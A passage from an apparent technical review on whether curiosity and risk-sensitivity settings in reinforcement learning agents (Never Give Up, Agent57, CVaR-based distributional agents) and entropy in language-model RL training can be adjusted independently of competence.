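Random network distillation had a side effect that matters for whether curiosity and risk appetite can be tuned independently. Once the agent had collected all the rewards it could reliably get, it often kept playing with dangerous objects, such as by jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and survive, and so were rare in the agent's experience.

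The agent probably took risks because the novelty was in dangerous places, rather than because it preferred risk itself, and the researchers did not test it on gambles with known odds. Even so, a designer who wanted a curious but careful agent would have got one that kept going into danger.

The way an agent's future curiosity rewards are added up could instead make it too cautious. If the sum stops when the game ends, an agent that dies loses the rewards for everything it might have discovered later. Burda and colleagues therefore let the sum continue into the next game, and agents with no task reward explored more rooms. When the researchers added the task reward, the change still led agents to find more rooms but had little effect on their scores.

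### Thirty-two policies in one network

*Never Give Up* (Puigdomènech Badia, Sprechmann and colleagues, 2020) describes a DeepMind agent whose network takes the curiosity coefficient as an input. The agent's intrinsic reward combines novelty within one game with novelty over the whole of training.

To measure novelty within a game, the agent stores features of each screen in a memory that empties when a new game begins. It compares the current screen with the most similar entries to estimate n, the number of times it has been somewhere similar in that game. The bonus is roughly 1/√n, which is 1 for n = 1, 0.5 for n = 4 and 0.1 for n = 100. The agent multiplies this by a factor between 1 and 5 that comes from random network distillation and falls as the screen grows familiar over training. Because the factor never falls below 1, the agent can still get a bonus in a new game for reaching a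 place it has visited in thousands of earlier ones.

The features are inverse-dynamics features, which helped in a test with random mazes where each piece of wall changed colour at random at every step. An agent with the trained features searched a new maze systematically, following each branch to its end before turning back. Agents with random features, or with random network distillation alone, learned only to avoid the walls, because moving between two squares already produced endless new colour patterns. Random network distillation therefore still had the noisy-television problem when the screens themselves kept changing.

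The full agent learns 32 policies, each with its own curiosity coefficient, β, between 0 and 0.3. If an agent reaches a screen with a bonus of 0.5 and a familiarity factor of 2, the intrinsic reward is their product, 1. That reward is worth 0.3 points under the most curious policy and nothing under the policy with β = 0. All 32 policies share one network, which receives the policy's number as an input, so a user can switch curiosity off by selecting the policy with β = 0.

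That policy produced the published scores. It beat the average human on 51 of the 57 games in the standard Atari set, so a competent agent can clearly have its curiosity bonus switched off. The researchers then changed the maximum coefficient from 0.3 to 0.2 or 0.5 and again recorded the scores of the policy with β = 0:

| Game | Maximum β of 0.2 | Maximum β of 0.3 | Maximum β of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
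| *Pong* | 20.3 | 19.6 | 16.8 |
| *Breakout* | 525 | 533 | 452 |
| *Venture* | 2,300 | 1,700 | 2,000 |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 6,900 | 10,400 | 11,300 |
| *Pitfall!* | 3,300 | 8,400 | 1,300 |
| *Private Eye* | 40,600 | 100,000 | 44,500 |

The policy that produced these scores had a curiosity coefficient of zero in every column. Only the curiosity of the other policies in the network varied, yet this policy's scores changed, sometimes by a lot. The figures are noisy because the main experiments averaged only three training runs. The gap in *Private Eye* also exaggerates the difference, because nearly all the points above about 40,000 come from two rewards of around 30,000 each. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues found little effect on average in games with frequent rewards, though scores in *Breakout* and *Pong* both fell at 0.5.

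The policies' shared network seems to explain some of the benefit and some of the harm. R2D2, an earlier agent without a curiosity bonus, never scored above zero in *Pitfall!*, while the uncurious policy in Never Give Up averaged 8,400. In the standard version, each policy trained only on games played with its own coefficient, so the uncurious one must have gained mainly through the shared weights. But in *Breakout*, the uncurious policy scored 533 against R2D2's 838, and the researchers suspected that features learned for curiosity were interfering.

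The coefficient's effect also depends on how a game is scored. One game may award single points and another thousands, so the same β can make an agent very curious in the first and barely curious in the second. A designer who wants the same degree of curiosity in a new game may need a different β.

### The random coin experiment

Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) tested this interference more cleanly in *Agent57*, which introduced the successor to Never Give Up. They placed an agent and a coin at random in an empty room of 15 by 15 squares. Stepping on the coin earned a reward of 1 and ended the episode, which could last up to 200 steps.

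An uncurious policy should walk straight to the coin, while a very curious one should avoid it because taking it ends the exploration. For example, if each new square is worth 0.05 after multiplication by β, a hundred new squares are worth 5, compared with 1 for the coin.

These agents choose an action by estimating its value, the total discounted reward that will follow. In Never Give Up, a single network estimates the values for all 32 policies, with task reward and curiosity reward already added together. The researchers trained this agent with larger and larger maximum curiosity coefficients and tracked the policy whose coefficient was 0. That policy failed to collect the coin more often as the others became more curious.

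That policy still had the same goal. The trouble arose because the network now had to produce very different values for different policies. If the curious policies' values run to 50, for example, a 2% error in them is as large as the whole reward for the coin. Training that reduces such errors can easily disturb the small differences in value that guide an uncurious policy to the coin.

Agent57 uses two networks, one for task reward and one for intrinsic reward, and adds their outputs:

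value = task value + β × intrinsic value

With this change, the uncurious policy did much better at large coefficients. The researchers also proved that estimating the two values separately and then adding them leads to the same best policy as estimating their sum, provided the calculation is exact. The interference therefore came from approximating the values with one limited network, not from an inherent conflict between curiosity and competence.

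This is some of the most direct evidence on independence that this line of work has produced. Two settings can be separate in the formula but interfere with each other in the trained system, and changing the system's structure can largely fix this. The experiment measured performance after 150 million frames, so the shared network might have caught up with more training. The room was also designed to be a hard case, because taking the coin ended the episode. Otherwise, curious and uncurious policies could both have started by collecting it.

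The same problem appears in real games. In *Surround*, a player can trap the opponent, score and return to the start, or keep moving into new positions. Never Give Up scored about as badly as random play, while the version with separate networks was nearly perfect. Across ten difficult games, Agent57's score (capped at the human level in each game) fell by more than 20% when the researchers recombined the two networks.

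Separate value estimates do not help every agent. In the random network distillation experiments on *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent with separate value outputs for the game and curiosity rewards did slightly worse than one with a single output when both rewards were summed only to the end of each game. The agent with separate outputs had only one policy, so it had no separate, uncurious policy that the curiosity reward could disrupt.

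### A bandit that chooses the setting

Never Give Up trained all 32 policies equally. Agent57 treats the choice of policy as a bandit problem, in which each policy is an arm and the reward is the game score. Before each game, the algorithm compares the policies' average scores and adds a bonus for those it has tried less often. It uses only recent games because the policies keep changing. During training, it also picks a policy at random half the time.

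Agent57 was the first agent to beat the average human on all 57 Atari games. The curiosity setting that scored highest differed from game to game. In *Hero*, a high setting was generally best throughout training. In *Gravitar*, *Crazy Climber*, *Beam Rider* and *James Bond*, more curious policies scored best early in training and less curious ones scored best later.

However, these settings changed patience along with curiosity. Agent57 paired a curiosity coefficient of 0 with a discount factor of 0.9999, and a coefficient of 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.99. A reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 90% of its value under the first pairing and almost none under the second. The researchers chose these pairings because task rewards are often rare and distant, while curiosity rewards arrive constantly. As a result, if switching policies improves the score, the improvement can't be attributed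 to either change alone. In an ideal agent, more patience would itself lead to more exploration.

Patience can matter a lot in *Skiing*, where the penalty for missed gates comes only at the end of the game, and the bandit quickly settled on a high discount factor. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues also gave R2D2 a bandit that chose among discount factors, with no curiosity reward. That agent beat the average human on 54 games, and its median score was higher than Agent57's. It scored below the average human only on *Montezuma's Revenge*, *Pitfall!* and *Private Eye*, which all require a long search for rewards. Much of the improvement from 51 games to 57 therefore came from patience and other changes, though curiosity seems to have been important for those last three.

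Agent57's results also do not show that competence stays the same as curiosity changes. The bandit chose the policy during both training and evaluation, so each result comes from a setting picked for its score. Choosing would have helped little if every setting had worked equally well.

Agent57 needed 78 billion frames to pass the human level on every game, or about 41 years of play at 60 frames a second. In *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), Kapturowski, Campos and colleagues cut this to 390 million frames, or about 75 days. Their agent, MEME, kept Agent57's family of policies, its bandit and its separation of task value from curiosity value. MEME trained every policy on all the recorded play, whichever policy had produced it. This made differences in scale between the policies' values more of a problem, so the researchers divided each policy's errors by their typical size to stop policies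 with large values from dominating the training.

*β-DQN* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) uses a bandit to choose among policies, without any novelty reward. A network, β, estimates how often the agent has taken each action in each situation. Some policies try actions whose estimated frequency is below a threshold, so raising the threshold produces more exploration. Other policies test actions that the agent may have overrated. The bandit chooses a policy for each game based on the policies' recent scores and how much they explore. Zhang and colleagues report better results than existing methods on a wide range of small games. They also point out that novelty bonuses often do worse than occasional random actions in games that need little exploration. Methods that set curiosity automatically use it to raise the score, which is useful for playing games but different from letting a designer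 choose an agent's character.

### Curiosity during training and afterwards

An agent can be curious during training but not afterwards. With random network distillation, the novelty bonus fades as the predictor improves. In Never Give Up, the bonus for novelty within a game never disappears, and the user chooses after training how curious the agent should be.

The researchers compared the finished policies with coefficients of 0 and 0.3. In *Q\*bert* and many other games, the two scored similarly, and the researchers think both had settled on pursuing the task. If so, changing the coefficient hardly changed the agent's curiosity in those games, and the similar scores are weak evidence that curiosity can be tuned independently of competence. In *Pitfall!* and *Beam Rider*, the two policies behaved very differently, and the uncurious one was better at its task. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, switching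 curiosity off after training lowered the score, apparently because the uncurious policy had not learned to connect early sacrifices with much later rewards.

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) studied how curiosity during training affects what simulated robots eventually learn. Each robot had wheels and an arm, and received commands such as "push red cube". Six verbs, six colours and five objects gave 180 possible commands. The robots trained on 60 of them, and the other 120 tested whether the robots could combine familiar words in new ways. Competence here means the share of those 120 untrained commands that a robot carried out.

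The robots' curiosity reward measured how much each new observation changed their internal estimate of the situation. The researchers compared three groups of ten robots. The first had no curiosity reward, the second had one for what they saw and felt, and the third had an additional one for spoken feedback about what they had just done. More curiosity led to faster learning. After 60,000 rounds of training, the most curious robots succeeded on 85.1% of the commands they hadn't been trained on, compared with 41% for those without curiosity.

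The uncurious robots' success rate rose to 80.8% after another 60,000 rounds of training. Without this longer run, the researchers might have concluded that curiosity doubles the ability to generalize. Tinker and colleagues instead conclude that curiosity speeds up learning but is not strictly necessary for this kind of generalization. They compared the longer run only with the curious robots' result at 60,000 rounds, so curious robots might also have improved with more training.

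Halfway through training, the curious robots often seemed to play, moving objects around without doing what the command asked. By the end, they went quickly and accurately to the goal. The curiosity reward changed how they learned, but the finished robots showed little sign of curiosity while carrying out commands.

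## Agents built with an adjustable risk setting

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent estimates only the average return of each action, where the return is the total discounted reward that follows. An average doesn't show how much returns vary, so a risk setting can't be based on it alone. In distributional reinforcement learning, the agent learns to predict the whole spread of returns that might follow each action, and the designer chooses how much weight the agent gives to low returns.

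### Averaging only the worst outcomes

The most common risk setting is conditional value at risk, or CVaR, which is the average of a chosen percentage of outcomes, counted from the worst up. Suppose a robot can take a shortcut or a detour, and each has ten equally likely returns. The shortcut returns 20 in nine cases and −50 in the tenth, where the robot crashes. The detour returns 12 in five cases and 8 in the other five.

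| Share of worst outcomes averaged | Shortcut | Detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (risk-neutral) | 13 | 10 | Shortcut |
| 80% | 11.25 | 9.5 | Shortcut |
| 50% | 6 | 8 | Detour |
| 10% | −50 | 8 | Detour |

The robot's beliefs about the two routes are the same in every row. CVaR reweights probabilities rather than applying a curved utility function, and it gives no weight to outcomes above the cutoff. At the 10% setting, the robot would still take the detour even if the shortcut's nine good outcomes were worth a million each.

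Dabney and colleagues built such a setting into a game-playing agent called an implicit quantile network. A quantile marks a point in the spread of returns. For example, the return falls below the 0.1 quantile 10% of the time. The network receives the game screen and a fraction between 0 and 1, and estimates the return at that quantile for each action. To choose an action, the agent does the following:

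1. It draws 32 random fractions between 0 and 1.
2. For each fraction, the network estimates the return of every action at that quantile.
3. The agent averages the 32 estimates for each action.
4. It takes the action with the highest average.

To apply CVaR at 10%, the agent draws its fractions between 0 and 0.1, so it averages only the worst tenth of its predicted outcomes.

The network learns quantiles through a lopsided penalty. For the 0.1 quantile, the penalty for an estimate that is too high is nine times the penalty for one that is too low by the same amount, so the estimate settles where about a tenth of returns fall below it.

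Learning the whole spread of outcomes does not seem to make the agent less capable. With a risk-neutral setting, its median score on 57 Atari games was 218% of the human level, compared with 79% for DQN, the older agent it extends, which learns only averages.

### Risk settings on six Atari games

Dabney and colleagues then trained agents with different risk settings on six of the games and compared their average scores, a risk-neutral measure. Two risk-averse settings clearly beat the neutral one on *Asterix* and *Assault*. The more averse of the two, CVaR at 10%, lost some points on *Q\*bert* and *Space Invaders*. A risk-seeking setting did markedly worse than the neutral one on three of the six games. The researchers had expected risk-seeking agents to explore better, but the differences in play did not always match their expectations.

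A perfectly trained risk-neutral agent would have the highest possible average score, because it is trained to maximize that score. If a risk-averse agent scores higher on average than a risk-neutral one, the risk-neutral agent's training must have been imperfect, and risk aversion must have partly made up for that. Dabney and colleagues suggest that risk aversion may act as a rule of thumb for staying alive, which earns more points in many games, but they leave the question open. A curiosity bonus can similarly help an agent that plans badly.

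This experiment is therefore poor evidence that risk attitude and competence are independent, since changing the risk setting raised some scores and lowered others. It also cannot show why the scores changed, because each agent used its setting throughout training. The setting therefore affected which situations the agent met and what it learned from them, as well as its final choices. The researchers measured scores but did not test how the trained agents ranked gambles with known odds.

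### An agent that takes the risk level as an input

A better test would train one agent and then change only the setting. Choi, Dance and colleagues (*Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, 2021) did this with a simulated wheeled robot that had to pass a series of waypoints without hitting anything. The robot's network received the risk level as an input, along with its sensor readings. During training, the researchers drew a new risk level at random for each episode. In the more successful of two versions, they also drew new levels whenever the network learned from stored experience, so it learned to evaluate the same events at many risk levels.

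They tested the robot in 50 simulated environments that it had not seen in training, with ten episodes in each. Competence here is the total reward, which counts progress and speed and takes off 10 points for a collision. The robot had either a narrow field of view or a wide one with few sensor rays:

| CVaR setting | Collisions per episode, narrow view | Reward, narrow view | Collisions per episode, sparse view | Reward, sparse view |
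|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (risk-neutral) | 1.15 | 459 | 0.55 | 505 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 452 | 0.42 | 508 |
| 50% | 0.59 | 451 | 0.29 | 512 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 404 | 0.19 | 488 |

Lowering the setting from 100% to 50% cut collisions by about half with either kind of sensor and changed the reward by less than 2%, so in this range the setting is close to an independent control. At 25%, the narrow-view robot lost 12% of its reward and had no fewer collisions than at 50%, while the sparse-view robot lost only 3% and had fewer collisions. The usable range of the setting therefore depends on the robot's sensor.

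The result also depends on the risk measure. The researchers trained another robot with a smoother rule that gives bad outcomes extra weight without ignoring the good ones. With the narrow view, this robot earned more reward than the CVaR robot at every setting they tried, but changing the setting had less effect on its collisions, which ranged only from 0.48 to 0.68.

Choi and colleagues tested whether raising the penalty for collisions would have the same effect, using a risk-neutral robot that took the size of the penalty as an input. Doubling the penalty cut its collisions from 1.23 to 0.81 with the sparse view but made almost no difference with the narrow one (1.60 against 1.58).

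The researchers also tested the trained networks on a real robot, using an office course of about 54 metres. Each agent made one run in each direction. The CVaR agent had no collisions at 25% and one at 75%, and took about the same time at both settings. A standard agent without a risk setting had five collisions. These results are encouraging for transfer from simulation to a real building, but two runs per setting are far too few to show that the risk setting still worked there.

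### What caution costs

The small cost of moderate caution in the navigation test may owe a lot to the task. Théate and Ernst (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive Policy with Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, designed three small grid worlds in which the safest route differs from the one with the highest average return. Their agent scores each action by

α × average return + (1 − α) × risk measure

where the risk measure is the value at risk, the level that the return falls below only 10% of the time. With α at 1 the agent is risk-neutral, and with α at 0 it considers only the risk. They set α to 0.5 and compared the agent with DQN:

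| Task | Average return, neutral | Average return, risk-averse | Worst-tenth level, neutral | Worst-tenth level, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky rewards | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.25 | −0.13 |
| Risky moves | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| Both | 0.35 | 0.33 | −1.03 | 0.02 |

In the task with risky rewards, one goal gives a reward of about 0.3. The other gives about 1 with 75% probability and about −1 otherwise, for an average of 0.5. The cautious agent learned the task well, but its average reward was 0.2 lower because it chose the safe goal. In the task that combined both kinds of risk, caution barely lowered the average reward because a safer route happened to be almost as good. Théate and Ernst tested only one intermediate value of α, so their results do not show how smoothly behaviour changes between the extremes.

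### Setting the risk level from unfamiliarity

A fixed risk level may suit some situations and not others. Schubert, Eimer and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Risk Adaptation in Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, let the agent set its own level according to how unfamiliar its surroundings are. They measured unfamiliarity with random network distillation, the method that curious agents use to find new places. A curious agent treats a large prediction error as a reward for going somewhere. This agent treats the same error as a reason to be careful there. If u is the error, scaled by its running average, the agent applies CVaR to a share of outcomes equal to

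e^(−u)

With no error, the share is 100% and the agent is risk-neutral. The share falls to 37% with an error of 1 and to 14% with an error of 2.

The researchers trained an agent to cross a grid past a strip of lava in a light south wind, then changed the wind to argue that no fixed risk setting is best everywhere. With a light north wind, the 10% setting did best, failing in 22% of episodes, compared with 33% for the worst setting. With a light east wind, the 90% setting did best, failing in 34%, compared with 49% for the worst. However, they compared about ten settings over only 100 episodes each, and chance alone would produce gaps of roughly that size.

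Tests on two simulated walking robots give better evidence. The researchers changed the ground friction and the robot's mass by up to 20% from one episode to the next. A fixed setting of 25% did fairly well on the four-legged robot and poorly on the one-legged one, and a setting of 75% did the reverse. The adaptive agent's final return was at least 14% higher than any other agent's on the four-legged robot and about level with the best on the one-legged one.

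The largest safety gain came in a task where a two-legged robot crossed rough ground and a fall ended the episode with a 100-point penalty. By the end of training, the adaptive agent's failure rate was a quarter of the neutral agent's and as little as a seventh of the rate for agents with fixed risk aversion, so some of the fixed agents fell more often than the neutral one. CVaR protects against low returns, which can come from barely moving as well as from falling. Agents at two of the fixed settings, 50% and 75%, earned more reward than the adaptive agent even though they fell more often.

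This agent probably does not have an adjustable risk attitude. Dabney and colleagues distinguish randomness in the world, which remains however much an agent learns, from the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates. Risk attitude usually concerns the randomness. The adaptive agent becomes cautious because it lacks experience, so its caution is closer to low confidence and fades as it learns. A designer who uses this method gets a safer learner but gives up direct control of the risk level.

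The method also ties caution to curiosity. When Schubert and colleagues trained the four-legged robot without changing its mass or friction, the agent did worst in the runs where it stayed most cautious, because it avoided unfamiliar places and explored too little to learn to walk well. On another walking task, the adaptive agent earned about 23% more than one with a fixed setting of 25%, but still less than the neutral agent.

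### Risk at each step and risk over the whole episode

The implicit quantile network and the agents based on it apply the risk setting at every step to the return still to come, without counting what they have already earned. Zhou and colleagues show that this can make an agent do poorly on the risk measure it is meant to optimize.

In their example, an agent makes two choices in a row. Each time it can accept a sure loss of 5 or take a gamble with a 90% chance of winning 100 and a 10% chance of losing 10. The agent wants the highest possible average over the worst 10% of outcomes, and it works backwards from the last choice:

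- At the second choice, the worst 10% of the gamble is a loss of 10, so the agent prefers to lose 5.
- At the first choice, it expects to lose 5 later. Gambling now would bring the total to 95 or −15, so the worst 10% is −15. Accepting the sure loss brings the total to −10, which is better.

The agent therefore loses 10 for certain. If it gambled both times, it would end with 200 in 81% of cases, 90 in 18%, and −20 in 1%. The worst 10% of those outcomes (the 1% at −20 and half of the 18% at 90) average 79.

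This agent estimates the odds correctly and has the risk attitude its designer chose, though an observer might think it absurdly timid or mistaken about the odds. It fails because the choices that look best at each step do not together form the best plan. *Beyond CVaR* (2025) describes this problem, called time inconsistency, as common in risk-sensitive decisions. The navigation robot and the agent that adapts to unfamiliarity also evaluate only future returns, so the same objection applies to them. A loss of competence at a very cautious setting might come partly from this flaw rather than from caution itself.

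A designer may have good reason to choose to judge risk at every step. According to *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025), applying CVaR at every step keeps an agent out of catastrophic states, whereas applying it once to the total favours better overall performance. But the agent needs a method that properly optimizes the step-by-step measure. Lim and Malik (2022) showed that the usual distributional agents learn policies that are optimal for neither measure, as Muni, Taboga and colleagues recount in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (2026).

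Zhou and colleagues address this with Trajectory Q-Learning, which uses everything that has happened so far in an episode to estimate its total return, including rewards already earned. In a small grid world, an ordinary implicit quantile network learned a route using only cells with a sure reward of 20. Trajectory Q-Learning found a route with a better average over the worst outcomes by also using cells that gave 100 three times in four. In a task of driving a car up a hill, it did much better when the random penalties were large, and about the same when they were small.

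### Keeping a running total

An agent does not need to remember its whole history. Bäuerle and Ott showed in 2011 that a running total of its rewards is enough. Their approach uses another way of writing CVaR for a share α of outcomes:

CVaR = the highest value, over all thresholds b, of b − (1/α) × (average shortfall below b)

In the two-gamble example, α is 0.1 and the best threshold is 90. Gambling twice falls short of 90 in only 1% of cases, which end at −20, a shortfall of 110. The average shortfall over all cases is therefore 1.1, and 90 − 10 × 1.1 is 79, as before.

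Once it has a threshold, the agent only has to keep its expected shortfall low. Suppose it loses the first gamble and stands at −10. Accepting the sure loss would leave it at −15, which is 105 short of the threshold of 90. Gambling again would give it a 90% chance of reaching the threshold exactly and a 10% chance of ending 110 short, for an average shortfall of 11, so it gambles. If it had won the first gamble, it would stand at 100, and neither option could take it below 90, so it could choose either.

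The agent's second choice therefore depends on how the first turned out, although its risk setting never changed. Someone who watched only the second choice could think that losing had made the agent bolder. If later rewards are not discounted, an agent with constant absolute risk aversion would not need to track its running total, because what it has already earned does not affect its choices.

The 2011 method is hard to use for learning because the agent gets feedback only at the end of an episode. Muni and colleagues spread the feedback over the episode by rewarding each step according to how it changes the shortfall. A single training run then covers every risk level. They tested this on a grid with a penalty of 1 for each move and 10 for entering a crater. As they lowered the setting from 100% to 1%, the agent entered fewer craters. Much of the change came at settings around 50 to 60%,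 where the agent switched from a short route to a longer, safer one. When there are only a few sensible routes, a designer can change the setting a lot with little effect and then see a sudden change in behavior.

Another approach tracks the current risk level instead of the rewards and updates that level after each event. It was also meant to produce a single policy for every setting, but *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (Godbout and Durand, 2025) proves that this is sometimes impossible. In the paper's example, agents that start at risk levels of 25%, 50% and 75% all reach the same state with the same current level of 50%, yet each needs a different action. A policy based only on the state and the current level cannot give all three the right one. Godbout and Durand recommend training separate policies for particular risk profiles. Their proof does not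 rule out a single policy that tracks rewards, like Muni and colleagues'.

In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) added a running total to a neural network agent at Google DeepMind and changed its risk level after training without changing its weights. In a grid with a safe reward of 1 and a reward of 3 surrounded by cells that gave a reward of −2 half the time, the agent went for the safe reward at cautious settings and more often for the larger one as the setting moved towards neutral. In some cases it earned nothing, which makes no sense under any attitude to risk. The researchers trace this to errors in choosing the starting total, which can make every action look equally good, so that the agent moves at random.

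They also built a risk-seeking version that judges its choices by the average of only the best share of outcomes. It could collect three sure rewards of 1 or take up to three gambles, each with an even chance of 1.5 or nothing. Gambling every time yields 4.5 with a probability of one in eight, but only 2.25 on average. At the most risk-seeking settings, the agent reached 4.5 about one time in eight, as expected. But when its first gamble failed, it could no longer reach the top outcome, so it valued every remaining action equally and again moved at random. To an observer, the agent would seem to play well until its first failed gamble and then lose its ability.

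Near the neutral setting, the same agent averaged about 2.6, while an ideal neutral agent would have earned about 2.99. Its competence therefore fell short even with almost no risk preference, and Ávila Pires and colleagues again attribute the shortfall to errors in the starting total. Tracking the running total solves the problem in theory, but a trained network still has to estimate the values accurately at every setting.

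### Risk settings in chess engines and cars

Chess engines have long had a simpler setting, called contempt, which makes an engine value a draw at less than half a win. The engine then avoids safe, drawn positions and accepts a greater risk of losing for a chance to win. Older versions of Stockfish offered this setting, and Leela Chess Zero, which chooses moves with a neural network, has its own version.

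Suppose an engine can force a draw or enter a sharp position with a 30% chance of winning, a 35% chance of drawing and a 35% chance of losing. With a draw worth 0.5 points, the sharp position is worth 0.475, so the engine takes the draw. If contempt lowers the value of a draw to 0.4, the sharp position is worth 0.44 and the engine plays on. If its estimates are right, it gives up 0.025 points on average. Against a weaker opponent, the same setting can raise its score, because engines normally base their estimates on the opponent's best replies and the real chance of winning may be higher. The setting's effect on playing strength therefore depends on the opponent, and a test against an equal opponent would not show how the engine performs against a weak one.

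Some driver-assistance systems let drivers choose between calmer and more assertive profiles. Tesla's include one called "Mad Max", which drives faster and changes lanes more often than the others. In October 2025 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, said it was seeking information from Tesla about this profile. Such a profile changes several driving behaviours at once, so it is a much less exact control than a CVaR level. Crash rates for each profile would help to show how assertiveness affects safety, but only if the comparison allowed for where and when drivers choose each one. A profile that people use mainly on motorways could look safer than a gentler one that they use in towns.

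## Exploration in language models

Language models have no exploration coefficient. The closest setting a user can adjust is the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each token. Developers can also make a model's answers more or less varied by changing how they train it.

### What temperature changes

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score. The software running the model divides the scores by the temperature, T, and converts them into probabilities:

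probability of a token ∝ exp(score / T)

Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10% at a temperature of 1. Other temperatures give:

| Temperature | Token A | Token B | Token C | Entropy H | exp(H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 0.35 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 52% | 28% | 20% | 1.02 | 2.8 |

Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is the sum of each probability multiplied by its natural logarithm, with the sign changed. It is zero when the model always makes the same choice. The last column is roughly the effective number of options, so it would be 2 for a model choosing evenly between two tokens. A model's policy entropy is its average entropy over the tokens in its answers.

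Changing the sampling temperature doesn't change a model's weights or how it ranks possible next tokens. It can still change measured competence, because some unlikely tokens are mistakes. If a higher temperature raises the chance of a mistake that ruins the output from 0.1% to 1% per token, the chance of writing 100 tokens without one falls from 90% to 37%.

Temperature also adds randomness regardless of what the model could learn. In the earlier bandit problem with one known and one unknown arm, trying the unknown arm was worthwhile with two pulls left but not with one. A higher temperature makes a model that favours the known arm try the unknown one more often in both cases.

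### Why training narrows a model's choices

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning on maths and coding problems that a program can check. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), works as follows:

1. The model writes several answers to the same problem.
2. The program marks each answer right or wrong.
3. The algorithm gives each answer an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers in eight are right, those two get about 1.7 and the others about −0.6.
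4. Training raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest.

Suppose a model tries a familiar method on a problem 80% of the time and an unusual one 20% of the time. If only the familiar method works, training makes the model use it even more often, and entropy falls. If only the unusual method works, training makes the model use that one more often, and entropy rises until the two methods are equally likely. Pretrained models tend to favour methods that work, so entropy falls overall.

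Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, derived an approximate formula for this effect:

change in entropy ≈ −η × covariance(log probability, probability × advantage)

Here η is the learning rate. The covariance is positive when the choices a model already favours also earn more reward than average. The derivation assumes a simplified model with a separate adjustable score for every choice. Even so, in a training run on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, the measured covariance and the fall in entropy followed very similar curves. A few tokens accounted for much of the effect. At the first training step, the top 0.02% of tokens had an average covariance of 5.65, compared with 0.003 for all tokens.

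### A law linking entropy to accuracy

Cui and colleagues trained 11 open models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters on maths or coding problems, and measured competence as accuracy on public tests. Entropy fell sharply at the start of every run while accuracy rose, and then both levelled off. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 training steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. A simple formula fitted the relationship between the two:

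R = −a exp(H) + b

In the equation R = b − a·exp(H), R is accuracy, H is policy entropy, and a and b are constants fitted to each model and set of training data. The term exp(H) is the effective number of options the model has per token. If a is 10 percentage points and b is 60, a model with two effective options per token would score 40%. With only one, it would score 50%, and further training could not raise its score. On this account, a model trades its ability to explore for accuracy, and stops improving when its entropy reaches zero.

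Cui and colleagues fitted the formula to the first 36 steps of training for the Qwen2.5 models, and it predicted accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for the same model.

None of this shows that losing entropy causes the gain in accuracy. Two quantities that change quickly and then level off together will often fit a smooth curve, whether or not one causes the other. To test whether a model has to lose entropy to become more accurate, an experimenter must control the entropy and measure the effect on accuracy.

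Cui and colleagues first tried the traditional bonus for high entropy. Small bonuses had little effect, a large one made entropy grow uncontrollably, and an intermediate one kept entropy stable without raising accuracy above that of other methods. They then tried restraining only the tokens with the highest covariance, which were at most 0.2% of the total. One version of this method raised Qwen2.5-32B's average score on seven maths tests from 45.8% to 52.2% and kept its entropy more than ten times as high as in the ordinary run. The fitted formula would have predicted a lower score at the higher entropy.

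The researchers limit their law to training without intervention on entropy, and say it may not be universal even there. They also found no relationship between the entropy level they maintained and the resulting accuracy.

Lowering entropy can raise accuracy by itself. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) describes a method that uses low entropy as the only reward, without any correct answers. The training makes a model give its most probable answers more consistently, which can raise accuracy when those answers are already right more often than its others. It would make the model worse on problems where its most probable answer is wrong.

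### Raising accuracy without lowering entropy

Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 17,000 maths problems with GRPO. In one run, they measured the model's entropy before training and used that value, 0.37, as a target. The algorithm strengthened a bonus for high entropy whenever entropy fell below the target and switched the bonus off whenever entropy rose above it.

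In this run, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school maths competition, rose from 10% to 34%, compared with 31% in the ordinary run. The gain should have been small if the model had to lose entropy to become more accurate. The table shows average accuracy over 64 attempts per question in these runs and two others. LiveCodeBench tests coding and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions, neither of which was in the training data.

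| Training | Final entropy | AIME 2024 | Average of five maths tests | LiveCodeBench | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 10.0 | 20.4 | 3.6 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.02 | 31.4 | 45.0 | 12.4 | 29.8 |
| Entropy held near its starting value | 0.31 | 34.0 | 45.4 | 6.3 | 29.7 |
| No negative advantages | 0.01 | 27.6 | 42.3 | 10.9 | 28.2 |
| No positive advantages | 0.88 | 29.8 | 42.7 | 3.6 | 33.7 |

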